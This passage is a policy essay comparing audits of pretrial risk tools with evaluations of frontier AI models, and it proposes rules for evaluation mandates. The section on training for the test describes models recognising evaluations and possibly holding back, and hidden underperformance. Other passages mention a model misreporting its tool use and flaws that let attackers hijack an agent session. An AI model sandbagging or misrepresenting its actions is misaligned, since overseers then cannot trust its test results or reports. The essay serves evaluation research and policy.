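The consultants looked for a way to fix the scoring itself. Dropping or reweighting items helped some groups and hurt others. Adjusting points by race would work arithmetically. For men's general scores in the 2014–15 data, matching White men would mean subtracting 1.4 points for Black men and 13.5 for Asian men, and adding 15.2 for Native American men. The National Institute of Justice warned that using race this way raises constitutional concerns about equal protection. The adjustment would also move many Native American men into higher risk categories, when the tool already placed fewer of them than of any other group in the lower ones.

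It is also mathematically impossible for an imperfect tool to be fair by every common definition when groups reoffend at different rates. Even if a score means the same thing in every group, the tool will usually label a larger share of the people who never reoffend as high risk in the group with more arrests. This limit doesn't excuse PATTERN's gap, because its scores don't yet mean the same thing in every group.

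The general tool's overprediction for Black men and women has grown. The consultants found no significant overprediction for Black men released in fiscal 2014 and 2015, but they found overprediction of 2 percentage points for 2016 and 3 for 2017. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) reported 6.6 points for 2019. For Black women, overprediction rose from 6.9 to 7.9 points in a single year. Changes in whom police arrest may explain part of the trend. The tool still ranked people well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, so the AUC alone would not have revealed the increase.

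Some critics object to how the department measures recidivism. In its *PATTERN Public Comment*, the ACLU argued that nobody can settle whether PATTERN is fair until the department deals with the tool's errors, its inputs and its definition of recidivism. That definition counts an arrest as reoffending even if prosecutors drop the case. In September 2023 the Bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect data on reconvictions instead. A year later the National Institute of Justice still could not say when the data would be ready.

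All the validations in these reviews covered people who left prison before January 2020, when the Bureau began using PATTERN. The consultants calculated afterward what each person would have scored. By August 2024, after four reports under a law that requires one every year, nobody had published a validation on people whose scores had affected their release. The next group studied would be the first to include such people, and the pandemic would complicate its results.

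Unlike SB 36, the First Step Act requires the government to reduce disparities "to the greatest extent possible", and the federal government responded by rebuilding its tool, automating the scoring and changing the cutoffs between risk categories. But the attorney general decides what is possible, and the racial gap reported in the December 2021 review also appeared in the next two reviews.

### Why Virginia is switching

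Virginia began a project in the summer of 2022 to try the PSA, although its own tool, the VPRAI, had not failed an audit. NAPSA's table lists no racial bias in the 2016 study of the VPRAI. Three local agencies were using the PSA by April 2024.

The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Report on Pretrial Services Agencies* (2025) gives practical advantages. The PSA scores its three outcomes separately, whereas the VPRAI combines everything into one risk level. Staff can also score the PSA without interviewing anyone, so they can assess every eligible person before the first court appearance. They had not managed that with the VPRAI in the pilot areas. In the year to June 2025, the three agencies reported assessing 8,197 of 8,431 eligible people, or 97 percent. (The report's breakdown by race covers only 5,592 people assessed with the PSA that year, so the two counts must be using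 different definitions, or one of them is wrong.)

The department's published reasons for Virginia's switch from the VPRAI to the PSA are coverage and convenience. It cites no study in which the VPRAI predicted badly or the PSA predicted better, though validation may have come up in unpublished discussions.

Those are fair reasons, since a tool can't inform a decision about someone whom staff never assessed, and a validation study leaves such people out of its AUC. But the PSA will also be applied to a different population than the VPRAI was, because it will include people whom staff used to miss. Five more agencies are due to start using the PSA by mid-2027, and the department expects statewide use by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether Virginia will check the PSA against its own cases before then.

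### The Pretrial Justice Institute's reversal

One prominent supporter abandoned pretrial tools for reasons other than a failed validation. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a nonprofit that had promoted the tools for years, announced in February 2020 that they could no longer be part of its solution for pretrial justice. It argued that the tools rely on data shaped by structural racism and deepen the inequality in those data, no matter how good the science behind them is.

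More validation could not have answered this objection. A study that finds a tool well calibrated by race compares its scores with arrests, so if police arrest Black people too readily, the comparison contains the same bias as the tool. But a judge without a tool still sees the arrest record and may rely on it more heavily, in a way nobody can check, which weakens the institute's position.

Courts kept using these tools after the withdrawal. Virginia started its PSA project two years later, and by 2026 all 58 of California's county courts were using some tool.

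### How Kentucky's judges used the scores

The best evidence on how risk scores affect decisions comes from Kentucky. HB 463, a state law that took effect in June 2011, required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. It also told them to release people at low or moderate risk without money bail unless they gave a reason for doing otherwise, which could be just a few words.

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare bail decisions and their results before and after the law took effect, following them for several years. If the scores changed what judges did, the bail figures should have changed in the summer of 2011, when the law took effect.

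The findings changed how the tools were used. The share of defendants granted release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points almost immediately. The share actually released before trial rose much less, presumably because many of those who no longer had to pay bail would have managed to pay it.

Kentucky judges then gradually returned to their old habits, and within a few years the overall release rate was lower than before the law. If judges had always followed the presumption, about 90 percent of defendants would have received release without money bail at the first decision, but 29 percent did. Missed hearings and new arrests also increased somewhat after the law, although advocates had promised more releases without an increase in either.

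Stevenson's design gives stronger evidence about the jump than about the decline. A sudden change in the month a law takes effect is hard to attribute to anything else, though HB 463 also changed drug sentencing and other parts of criminal justice. A slow decline over several years could have many causes, including a change in the mix of defendants or worry among local officials. The study provides little evidence about the PSA in particular, because Kentucky used an older tool in 2011 and adopted the PSA only in 2013.

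Still, the gap between 90 and 29 percent is too large to blame on the tool's accuracy. Raising the AUC from 0.65 to 0.75 would not have changed most of those decisions. Validation assumes that someone will use the score, and in Kentucky the failure to use it was a bigger problem than its accuracy.

### What a recommendation adds to a score

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Alex Albright uses the same law to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the advice that usually accompanies it. Albright points out that Kentucky's judges could already see risk levels before HB 463. The law added a recommendation for leniency, but only for people at low or moderate risk.

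Two defendants can have nearly the same record even though one falls at the top of the moderate range and the other at the bottom of the high range. Before the law, a judge saw both risk levels and no advice. Afterward, the judge saw the same levels, plus a recommendation to release the moderate-risk defendant without money bail. If decisions about that defendant then change more than decisions about the high-risk one, the recommendation is the likely cause, since the information about risk is the same as before.

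Albright found that the recommendation increased lenient decisions in these borderline cases by 40 percent, for example from 30 defendants in 100 to 42. One explanation is that judges can point to the recommendation if someone they release commits a violent crime. That makes leniency less risky for judges even if they learn nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation.

In an earlier paper, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Albright found that judges overrode the lenient default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar White defendants. A tool could therefore be perfectly calibrated by race while judges treated people with the same score differently, and an audit of the scores alone would miss this.

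Stevenson's and Albright's findings are compatible, because advice can strongly affect close cases even if judges ignore it in many others, and a strong initial effect can fade.

Virginia is changing its recommendations to judges as well as its risk scores. With the VPRAI, staff use a decision framework called the Praxis to recommend release or detention. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services is replacing the Praxis with the PSA's release matrix, which gives advice only on conditions of release. If Albright is right, losing the recommendation to release or detain could affect judges more than gaining a better score.

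Bail practice can change a lot without a new tool, as it did in Virginia before the PSA pilots. In the year to June 2017, 34 percent of people starting pretrial supervision there had not had to put up money first. In the year to June 2022, the figure was 62 percent. The figures don't show how much of that rise came from the Praxis, other policies, or judges changing their minds.

### AI releases that changed after evaluations

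AI developers can act on a bad result more directly than a county can, because the company that runs the test usually also decides whether to release the model. Since May 2025, several companies have cited an evaluation as the reason for delaying or restricting a model or adding safeguards.

| Model | Result, according to the developer | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold for weapons help | Released it with stronger safeguards |
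| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definite evidence that it had reached High in biology, but possible | Treated it as High and released it with extra safeguards |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | More tests needed, and the worst-case version then stayed below High | Postponed the release by several weeks |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Could not rule out High in cybersecurity | Released it with extra safeguards and held back some access |
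| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unusually strong at cyberattacks | Gave it only to selected organizations |
| Astra, September 2026 | Crossed Critical in cybersecurity | Paused some internal work, then released it with monitoring and restricted access |

No developer abandoned its model in these cases. Developers usually responded to a worrying result by attaching a condition to the model's release, much like requiring a released defendant to check in. Of these models, only Claude Mythos Preview was kept from the general public, and Anthropic later sold a successor, Fable, with stronger safeguards.

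Most of the evidence that test results led companies to restrict or delay their models comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic can show that they restricted a model after testing it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they would have done so without the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that gpt-oss was delayed because it needed more safety tests. That may fully explain the delay, but companies postpone products for many reasons. A limited release like that of Mythos Preview can also suit a company that is short of computing capacity.

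Outside evidence supports parts of the companies' accounts. Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and also found exceptional cyber abilities, so Anthropic's description of the danger was not merely promotional. METR reviewed the method behind the gpt-oss tests and later published an account of its advice. Neither source shows what happened when the company involved met to choose a release date.

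The clearest outside evidence concerns safeguards. In September 2025, the US government's CAISI described two security flaws it had found in ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over the agent's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Britain's institute sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Here an outside body found a specific problem and the product changed as a result, which no one can document for San Francisco. But an engineer could patch these flaws without delaying anything, whereas a finding that a model is too capable is much harder to act on.

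Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 is the closest example of an outsider affecting a release. Anthropic did not release that version, but companies expect to replace early versions anyway, so it is hard to say how much difference the advice made.

### When the policy changed instead

A company that doesn't like what a threshold requires can also change the requirement. The evidence for this is better in one respect, because anyone can compare two published versions of a safety framework, although the comparison doesn't show why the company made the change.

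Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The security standard for the new model no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee set on stealing the model. The new version may have been more realistic, since few companies can stop a determined insider, but Anthropic relaxed the standard only the week before it announced that it had met it.

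OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs, as a category with its own thresholds, and said it would handle the risk through other policies. It also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, under conditions that included announcing the change publicly and keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's. A model could therefore get the same score as before but face weaker requirements because of another company's release.

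The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its policy with the version organized around risk reports. The old policy had committed the company to pause if a model's abilities outgrew its safeguards, whatever competitors did, while the new one made such a pause depend partly on whether Anthropic was ahead of them. One reason the company gave was that the science of evaluation was often too weak to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold.

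The government repaired PATTERN after auditors found faults in it, whereas Anthropic loosened the link between its tests and its thresholds after finding that the tests could not support them. But a biology test is harder to repair than PATTERN's table of points, and a company that stops work while its rivals continue may not make anyone safer.

The attorney general also changed PATTERN's cutoffs, so changing a threshold isn't in itself a sign of bad faith. But the Justice Department published an estimate of how many people in each group would change categories and how often people in each new category had reoffended, so readers could see what the change involved even if they disagreed with it. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard, it published the new wording but no comparable estimate of how much more likely theft had become.

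A company may also keep the wording of its framework and dispute what it means. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused it of breaking SB 53. The group argued that once OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity, its framework required safeguards against the model acting against its users' or developers' wishes, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that it had complied, saying that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods and that its tests had not shown that ability. It also said the framework's wording was ambiguous.

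The two sides agreed on the cybersecurity classification but disagreed about what it required OpenAI to do under a sentence that OpenAI had written. It is unclear whether California's attorney general took up the complaint.

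## Where does the comparison fail?

Several differences could make the pretrial lessons irrelevant. The most serious is that courts check pretrial tools against events that happen every week, whereas the catastrophes AI evaluators worry about have never happened.

### No catastrophes to count

New Mexico's researchers could check the PSA against about 650 cases with a new violent arrest or charge, but nobody has recorded a case in which an AI model helped someone kill thousands of people. Without such cases, nobody can yet calculate an AUC for a biology test or use outcomes to tell a perfect test from a worthless one.

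A capability threshold rests on smaller claims that researchers can check without a catastrophe. If a high score on a biology test indicates danger, people who use a high-scoring model should get further in a laboratory than people who don't. We would also expect to find criminals using models for the kinds of attack that evaluations found the models capable of. Developers' pre-release forecasts should match what their models do after release.

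### Trials in a laboratory

An uplift trial measures how much a model adds to what people can do without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest one in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete a series of tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease.

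Biology tests had suggested that the models would help a great deal. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to lessons METR (2026) published from one of the researchers who ran the trial. Forecasters expected AI to more than double the share of people who finished the core tasks.

| Share finishing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
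|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

So few people finished that the trial can't show that AI made no difference. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. There were also signs that AI helped modestly with growing cells, since 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

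The effect is much larger on computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. AI made them about four times as accurate, according to a comparison of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). A company that set its threshold using only the computer tasks would have expected far more help in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

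The laboratory result may already be out of date. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalyzed the participants' conversations and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organization RAND. In the original coding, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right DNA fragments, but only 12 of them (21 percent) assembled the fragments correctly. That made poor manual skill seem like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong fragments, and then used those. Only 29 people had used both the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate among people who could have succeeded was up to 41 percent.

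Bad advice from the models explains part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might show more uplift.

The trial shows that researchers can check a dangerous-capability evaluation against something other than another test, and that the results can surprise them. It cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $2.9 million for one leading set of biology questions. But it is only one trial, and all the models in it were strong ones from mid-2025, so it can't show whether higher-scoring models help people more than lower-scoring ones. Researchers could test this by giving different groups different models, and METR notes that adding a model is cheap once participants are in place.

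### Records of misuse

Cyberattacks happen often enough to be counted. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, listed 289 reported attacks from January 2023 to November 17, 2026 in which attackers used AI or credible evidence suggested they had. Cases in which AI carried out at least part of the attack with some autonomy rose from none of the 27 in 2024 to 13 of the 80 in 2025 and 79 of the 177 in 2026.

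That trend fits the rising scores on cyber evaluations, but it can't validate them. The database counts published reports, so the count may be rising because security firms are looking harder for AI. In 170 of the 289 cases, the reports don't name the model, so nobody can match the attack to a score. Similarly, a court couldn't validate the PSA if it knew how many people had missed hearings but not which people.

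Developers know more about their own users. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the study year to 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Their ratings measure how worrying an account's activity was, not whether an attack succeeded, and the study covers only accounts with enough detail to analyze.

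Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes selected cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), none involved Fable or the Mythos-class models, Anthropic's most capable. The safeguards on those models may have worked, criminals may have had too little access to them, or Anthropic may have missed something. The report lacks the cases that would test those models' evaluation scores, just as courts lack the outcomes that would test the risk scores of people whom judges jail.

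### Forecasts checked against real use

The closest thing to a pretrial validation is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model counted bad replies of 20 types, such as sexual content or lies about using a tool. The researchers used this count to forecast how often the new model would misbehave, and after release they ran the same count on real traffic.

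When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's older test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right 54 percent of the time on the same categories, barely better than chance. This is a reason to worry about relying on older tests that nobody has checked this way.

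For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. In San Francisco, by comparison, the national rates for missed hearings or new arrests differed from the county's own by a factor of at most 3.4.

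Williams and colleagues were studying their own method, and designers tend to report better results than independent researchers do. But this team registered its hypotheses in advance and reported that one of them failed, which makes selective reporting less likely.

Outsiders can make rougher predictions from public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replaced OpenAI's private conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were still within a factor of about three of the real rates on average. But for behavior involving longer tasks and tool use, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. A model could do the most damage in those settings, and the public conversations include few examples of them.

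This research weakens the objection for common misbehavior. Before release, developers can predict how often a model will misbehave, then check the prediction afterward, much as a county can with missed hearings. The research does little to answer the objection for rare catastrophes. If a model fails disastrously once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one case. The method also measures what models do with ordinary users, who seldom ask for help with a weapon.

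*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the link between evaluation results and real harm as unsolved. Mandates for dangerous-capability evaluations can therefore require evidence of validity, as pretrial audits do, but not an AUC. A developer that can't validate the final step from capability to catastrophe can still validate the earlier steps.

### Ability is not likelihood

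Reed's score of 5 for new arrests is a forecast about what people like Reed do, whereas a capability score is a claim about what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a definition under which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model might be able to help make a weapon but never do so because nobody asks or because a filter blocks the answer, so years without an attack would not prove the score wrong.

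The chance of harm depends heavily on things outside the model, such as how many people attempt an attack. Suppose a model raises each attacker's chance of success from 1 to 3 percent. If ten people a year attempt an attack, the expected number of successes per year rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If a thousand do, the same model raises it from 10 to 30.

But safety frameworks use capability to decide how much protection a model needs, so a threshold still implies a claim about danger. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests measuring how much closer a model brings a particular kind of attacker to causing harm. The same model could add little for a government weapons laboratory, which already has most of what it needs, and a great deal for a novice, who has almost nothing. It could also help the novice without making an attack feasible.

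Calibration still applies to dangerous-capability evaluations, but in an altered form, where the same score should mean the same amount of added help for the same kind of user. A safety framework can't include a rate for catastrophes the way a release matrix includes one for missed hearings, because any rate a company published would be a guess.

### Training for the test

Developers train the models they test, whereas defendants don't train for the PSA. That training can distort test results, sometimes by accident. According to the newsletter Torchbearer Community, OpenAI found in early 2026 that leading models could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, from memory, and stopped reporting scores on it.

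A company wants a high score on a coding test, but if it is in a hurry to release its model, it would prefer a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation. Larkfield could get a low score by removing the biological knowledge that a weapon maker needs, which would make the model safer. It could also train the model to answer such questions badly while the knowledge remained. Testers can try to distinguish the two by training the ability back in, much as OpenAI's researchers tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible.

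Models can also distort a result by recognizing the test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labeled as tests at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations and about 5 percent of real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might even behave worse in a test than in real use, because it can tell that nothing in the simulation is real.

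Even a randomized trial can give misleading results if the model recognizes that it is being tested. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) raises the possibility that an apparent dip in Claude Opus 4.6's help with biology occurred because the model recognized the trial and held back. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

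A test can still be informative when a model recognizes it, though. The same paper cites research in which models whose output stated that they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that some high-stakes tasks would look suspicious to a model in any setting. If a task would arouse the same suspicion in real use, the test is still a reasonable guide to how the model would behave there.

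The developers of a model called Beam compared how often it mentioned being tested during evaluations and during ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar rates except on one test of attempts to get around its safeguards. It also warns that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Comparing scores with later events is even more important for AI evaluations than for pretrial tools, because a developer can't easily tune a model against events that haven't happened yet. But the pretrial timetable doesn't suit AI evaluations. Courts have used the PSA's nine factors for years without the factors becoming less useful, whereas an AI test can lose its value as soon as its questions enter the training data.

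### The cost of a mistake

An evaluation that misses a dangerous capability could lead to thousands of victims, far more than one defendant might hurt if the PSA underestimates their risk. A county can also learn from its mistakes and adjust, but a society might not get that chance if a model helps start a pandemic.

The contrast is slightly overstated, because an error in a scoring tool can affect thousands of people, as PATTERN's errors did. But those prisoners were alive to benefit from the correction, and the Justice Department could make it without recalling anything.

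The size of the possible harm changes how much evidence a decision requires. If a missed danger and a needless safeguard are equally bad, a company should add the safeguard when the chance of danger exceeds 50 percent. If the missed danger is 1,000 times as bad, that threshold falls to about 0.1 percent.

No current biology test could reliably bring the chance below 0.1 percent. If every safeguard were that small a burden compared with the harm, the evaluation would be a ritual audit, because the company should add the safeguards whatever the score. Evaluations matter most when the safeguards are a heavy burden, such as withholding a model or blocking questions that legitimate scientists need to ask. Courts face a milder form of the same trade-off, since they need a risk score to justify a month in jail but hardly need one to justify a text reminder.

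New Mexico's approach of continuing to use the tool while fixing the records doesn't transfer well. METR's post proposes trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model, but only where a company can tighten safeguards after release. Nobody can reliably tighten safeguards on a model that people have already downloaded.

### Secret questions

The PSA fits in a one-page table, so anyone can check Reed's score. Publishing a biology test as fully as SB 36 requires for pretrial tools could help people make biological weapons and let future models train on the answers.

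Hong and colleagues used a stand-in virus, published their success criteria and results, and had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assess the risks and authorize publication. This lets readers question the conclusions without learning how to make anything dangerous.

Some tests will remain entirely closed. Federal agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking leading models, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Classifying the tasks may be justified, but then someone with clearance has to check the work. The public could still learn who that person is and whether they found the test valid. Only the pretrial rule's duty to publish enough for others to judge the evidence still applies, with a trusted reviewer checking the rest.

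### Too few models to compare

Dozens of counties use the PSA, so researchers can compare its results across places and populations. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so there are few models to check a dangerous-capability test against. If two of six models turned out to be dangerous, a test that ranked models at random would still put those two at the top one time in 15. A correct ranking would therefore be weak evidence that the test would work on a seventh model.

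Researchers can count something other than models, however. Hong and colleagues counted people, and Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million conversations. Larger samples make each measurement more precise, but they don't show that a result for one company's model applies to another's.

Having few companies is also an advantage, because a regulator could ask every leading developer to run the same test, while California has struggled for years to combine the records of 58 counties. Sheahan and Carroll ran a common test on a small scale, giving 10,000 public prompts to 15 models from four companies and using an OpenAI model to judge the answers. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic developed, and the two rankings of those models almost matched.

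They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI's models. A different judge produced nearly the same ranking, but that judge was also OpenAI's. Agreement between two tests doesn't validate them, because both might be measuring ordinary carelessness instead of serious danger. Local validation therefore still matters, but for each company rather than each county.

### Medicine as a closer model

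Hong and colleagues borrowed their method from medicine, where researchers routinely measure what a treatment adds. They assigned people at random, kept graders from knowing who had used AI, registered their main outcome in advance and followed a standard for reporting clinical trials. This design is better suited than a pretrial validation to measuring what a model adds, because a validation only compares scores with outcomes and has no group without the tool.

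The comparison is weaker on timing, because four leading models came out while the trial was running, whereas a drug stays the same throughout its trial. Medical researchers also often measure a proxy for the harm, such as blood pressure for strokes, but they can eventually count the strokes.

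## What should a rigorous evaluation mandate contain?

A rigorous mandate should specify, before anyone tests a model, what the developer must do after each possible result, including an unclear one. Otherwise the developer can complete an excellent evaluation and then ignore the result. Most of the other rules proposed here are meant to make the result trustworthy enough to act on.

A mandate also needs enforcement. California's pretrial law has no penalties, so it offers little evidence about enforcement, but several teams have studied the effects of New York City's law on hiring software, which does have them.

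### New York City's audit law

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain hiring software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Auditors compare how often the software selects people of each sex and race. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and requires no action when the ratio is low.

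*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

The other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, and each employer judges this for itself. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one may need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because outsiders can't distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that the law doesn't cover. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

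The published audits probably look better than the unpublished ones. In the first study, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some said they had clients who paid for an audit and never posted it. Those employers had a reason to hide a bad ratio, since publishing it could help someone sue them for discrimination.

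In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of them. They also found serious faults in the audits themselves. Some auditors used invented applicants with randomly generated scores, which can't show how the software treats real people. In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Some companies replaced each old report with the new one, and without version numbers, readers often couldn't tell whether the software had changed.

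In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. That department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

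The city fully accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits. The city declined to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. That lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because most test complaints were misrouted. The department has since gained money, staff and a data analysis division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). It is unclear whether this has led to more enforcement of the hiring law.

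Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers responded to the law by avoiding the software altogether, even without enforcement. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because no law requires employers to audit the people who read applications instead.

An AI mandate can avoid the coverage problem more easily because computing power and revenue are measurable, so a regulator can list the companies the law covers. But null compliance would return wherever a law lets a company decide whether it has "substantially modified" a model. The regulator should make that decision, and it needs staff who can redo a sample of the evaluations.

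### Test again after changes

Missed hearings in Bernalillo County rose after another court ordered extra hearings. A county on California's three-year timetable might not notice such a change for years. A mandate should require a new evaluation whenever a developer trains a model further, gives it new tools, loosens its safeguards or opens it to new kinds of users. It should also require one every six months, because attackers find better ways to use a model even when it hasn't changed.

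Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors would examine a company's management once or twice a year and review new releases and serious incidents as they happen. Software would monitor the model's behavior continuously. An audit's conclusion would lapse once its assumptions no longer held.

Repeated audits could become expensive. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic outside audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. At those prices, a company that bought an audit for every monthly model update would spend $3.6 million to $7.2 million a year. It would be cheaper to run a short automated test after each update and a full evaluation only if the score changes noticeably.

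A company could get around that rule by making many small changes. If a model's score rises from 30 to 32, 34, 36 and 38, no single step looks important. The regulator should therefore compare each score with the score of the last fully tested version. It would still have to decide how large a change matters, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that experts have not agreed on this.

### Define success in advance

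San Francisco's officials reported very different safety rates for the same program because they defined failure differently. AI testers could similarly disagree about whether a model has succeeded if it gets into a network but steals nothing. Before testing, the developer should file the tasks, the definition of success, the number of attempts and the threshold with the regulator. Brundage and colleagues also recommend registering plans in advance.

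Filing a plan takes little effort, but a fixed plan could discourage testers from investigating unexpected model behavior. The rule should therefore allow extra tests, but their results should only be able to add safeguards, not remove them. This would prevent a developer from using an easier test to override a bad result.

### Set a minimum for access and effort

New Mexico's researchers lacked jail logs, and San Francisco's officials drew a confident conclusion from 22 files. Local Law 144 has similar gaps. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the law's rules leave the auditor or a standards body to work out how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

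An AI mandate should give evaluators a version of the model that rarely refuses, access to its written reasoning, and the tools a determined attacker would have. It should specify the success rate that testers must rule out, rather than the number of attempts. Testers can then calculate how many attempts they need to rule out that rate with 95 percent confidence.

| Success rate to rule out | Attempts needed, allowing no successes | Attempts needed, allowing one success |
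|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The length of each attempt matters too, since Britain's AI Security Institute got much better results from the same models by letting them run longer. Testers could keep doubling the limit on each attempt until the results stop improving or the cost exceeds what the attacker in the threat scenario could afford. This gets expensive quickly, because each round costs more than all the earlier ones combined.

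Greater access also gives thieves more opportunities to steal the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices, in a test environment that the company can't watch. This reduces the risk of theft but doesn't eliminate it, and the remaining risk is a good reason to give only a few evaluators the deepest access.

### Let someone else choose the auditor

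Yolo County's probation department chose and paid the consultants who checked its pretrial risk tool. The evidence that payment alone distorts results is weaker than the evidence about designers who study their own tools. But Brundage and colleagues write that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

The regulator should choose the evaluator from an accredited list and pay it from a levy on developers. Developers could still test in-house and hire any other evaluators they liked. Letting a developer reject one name from the list would help it avoid an unsuitable evaluator without letting it shop for a lenient one.

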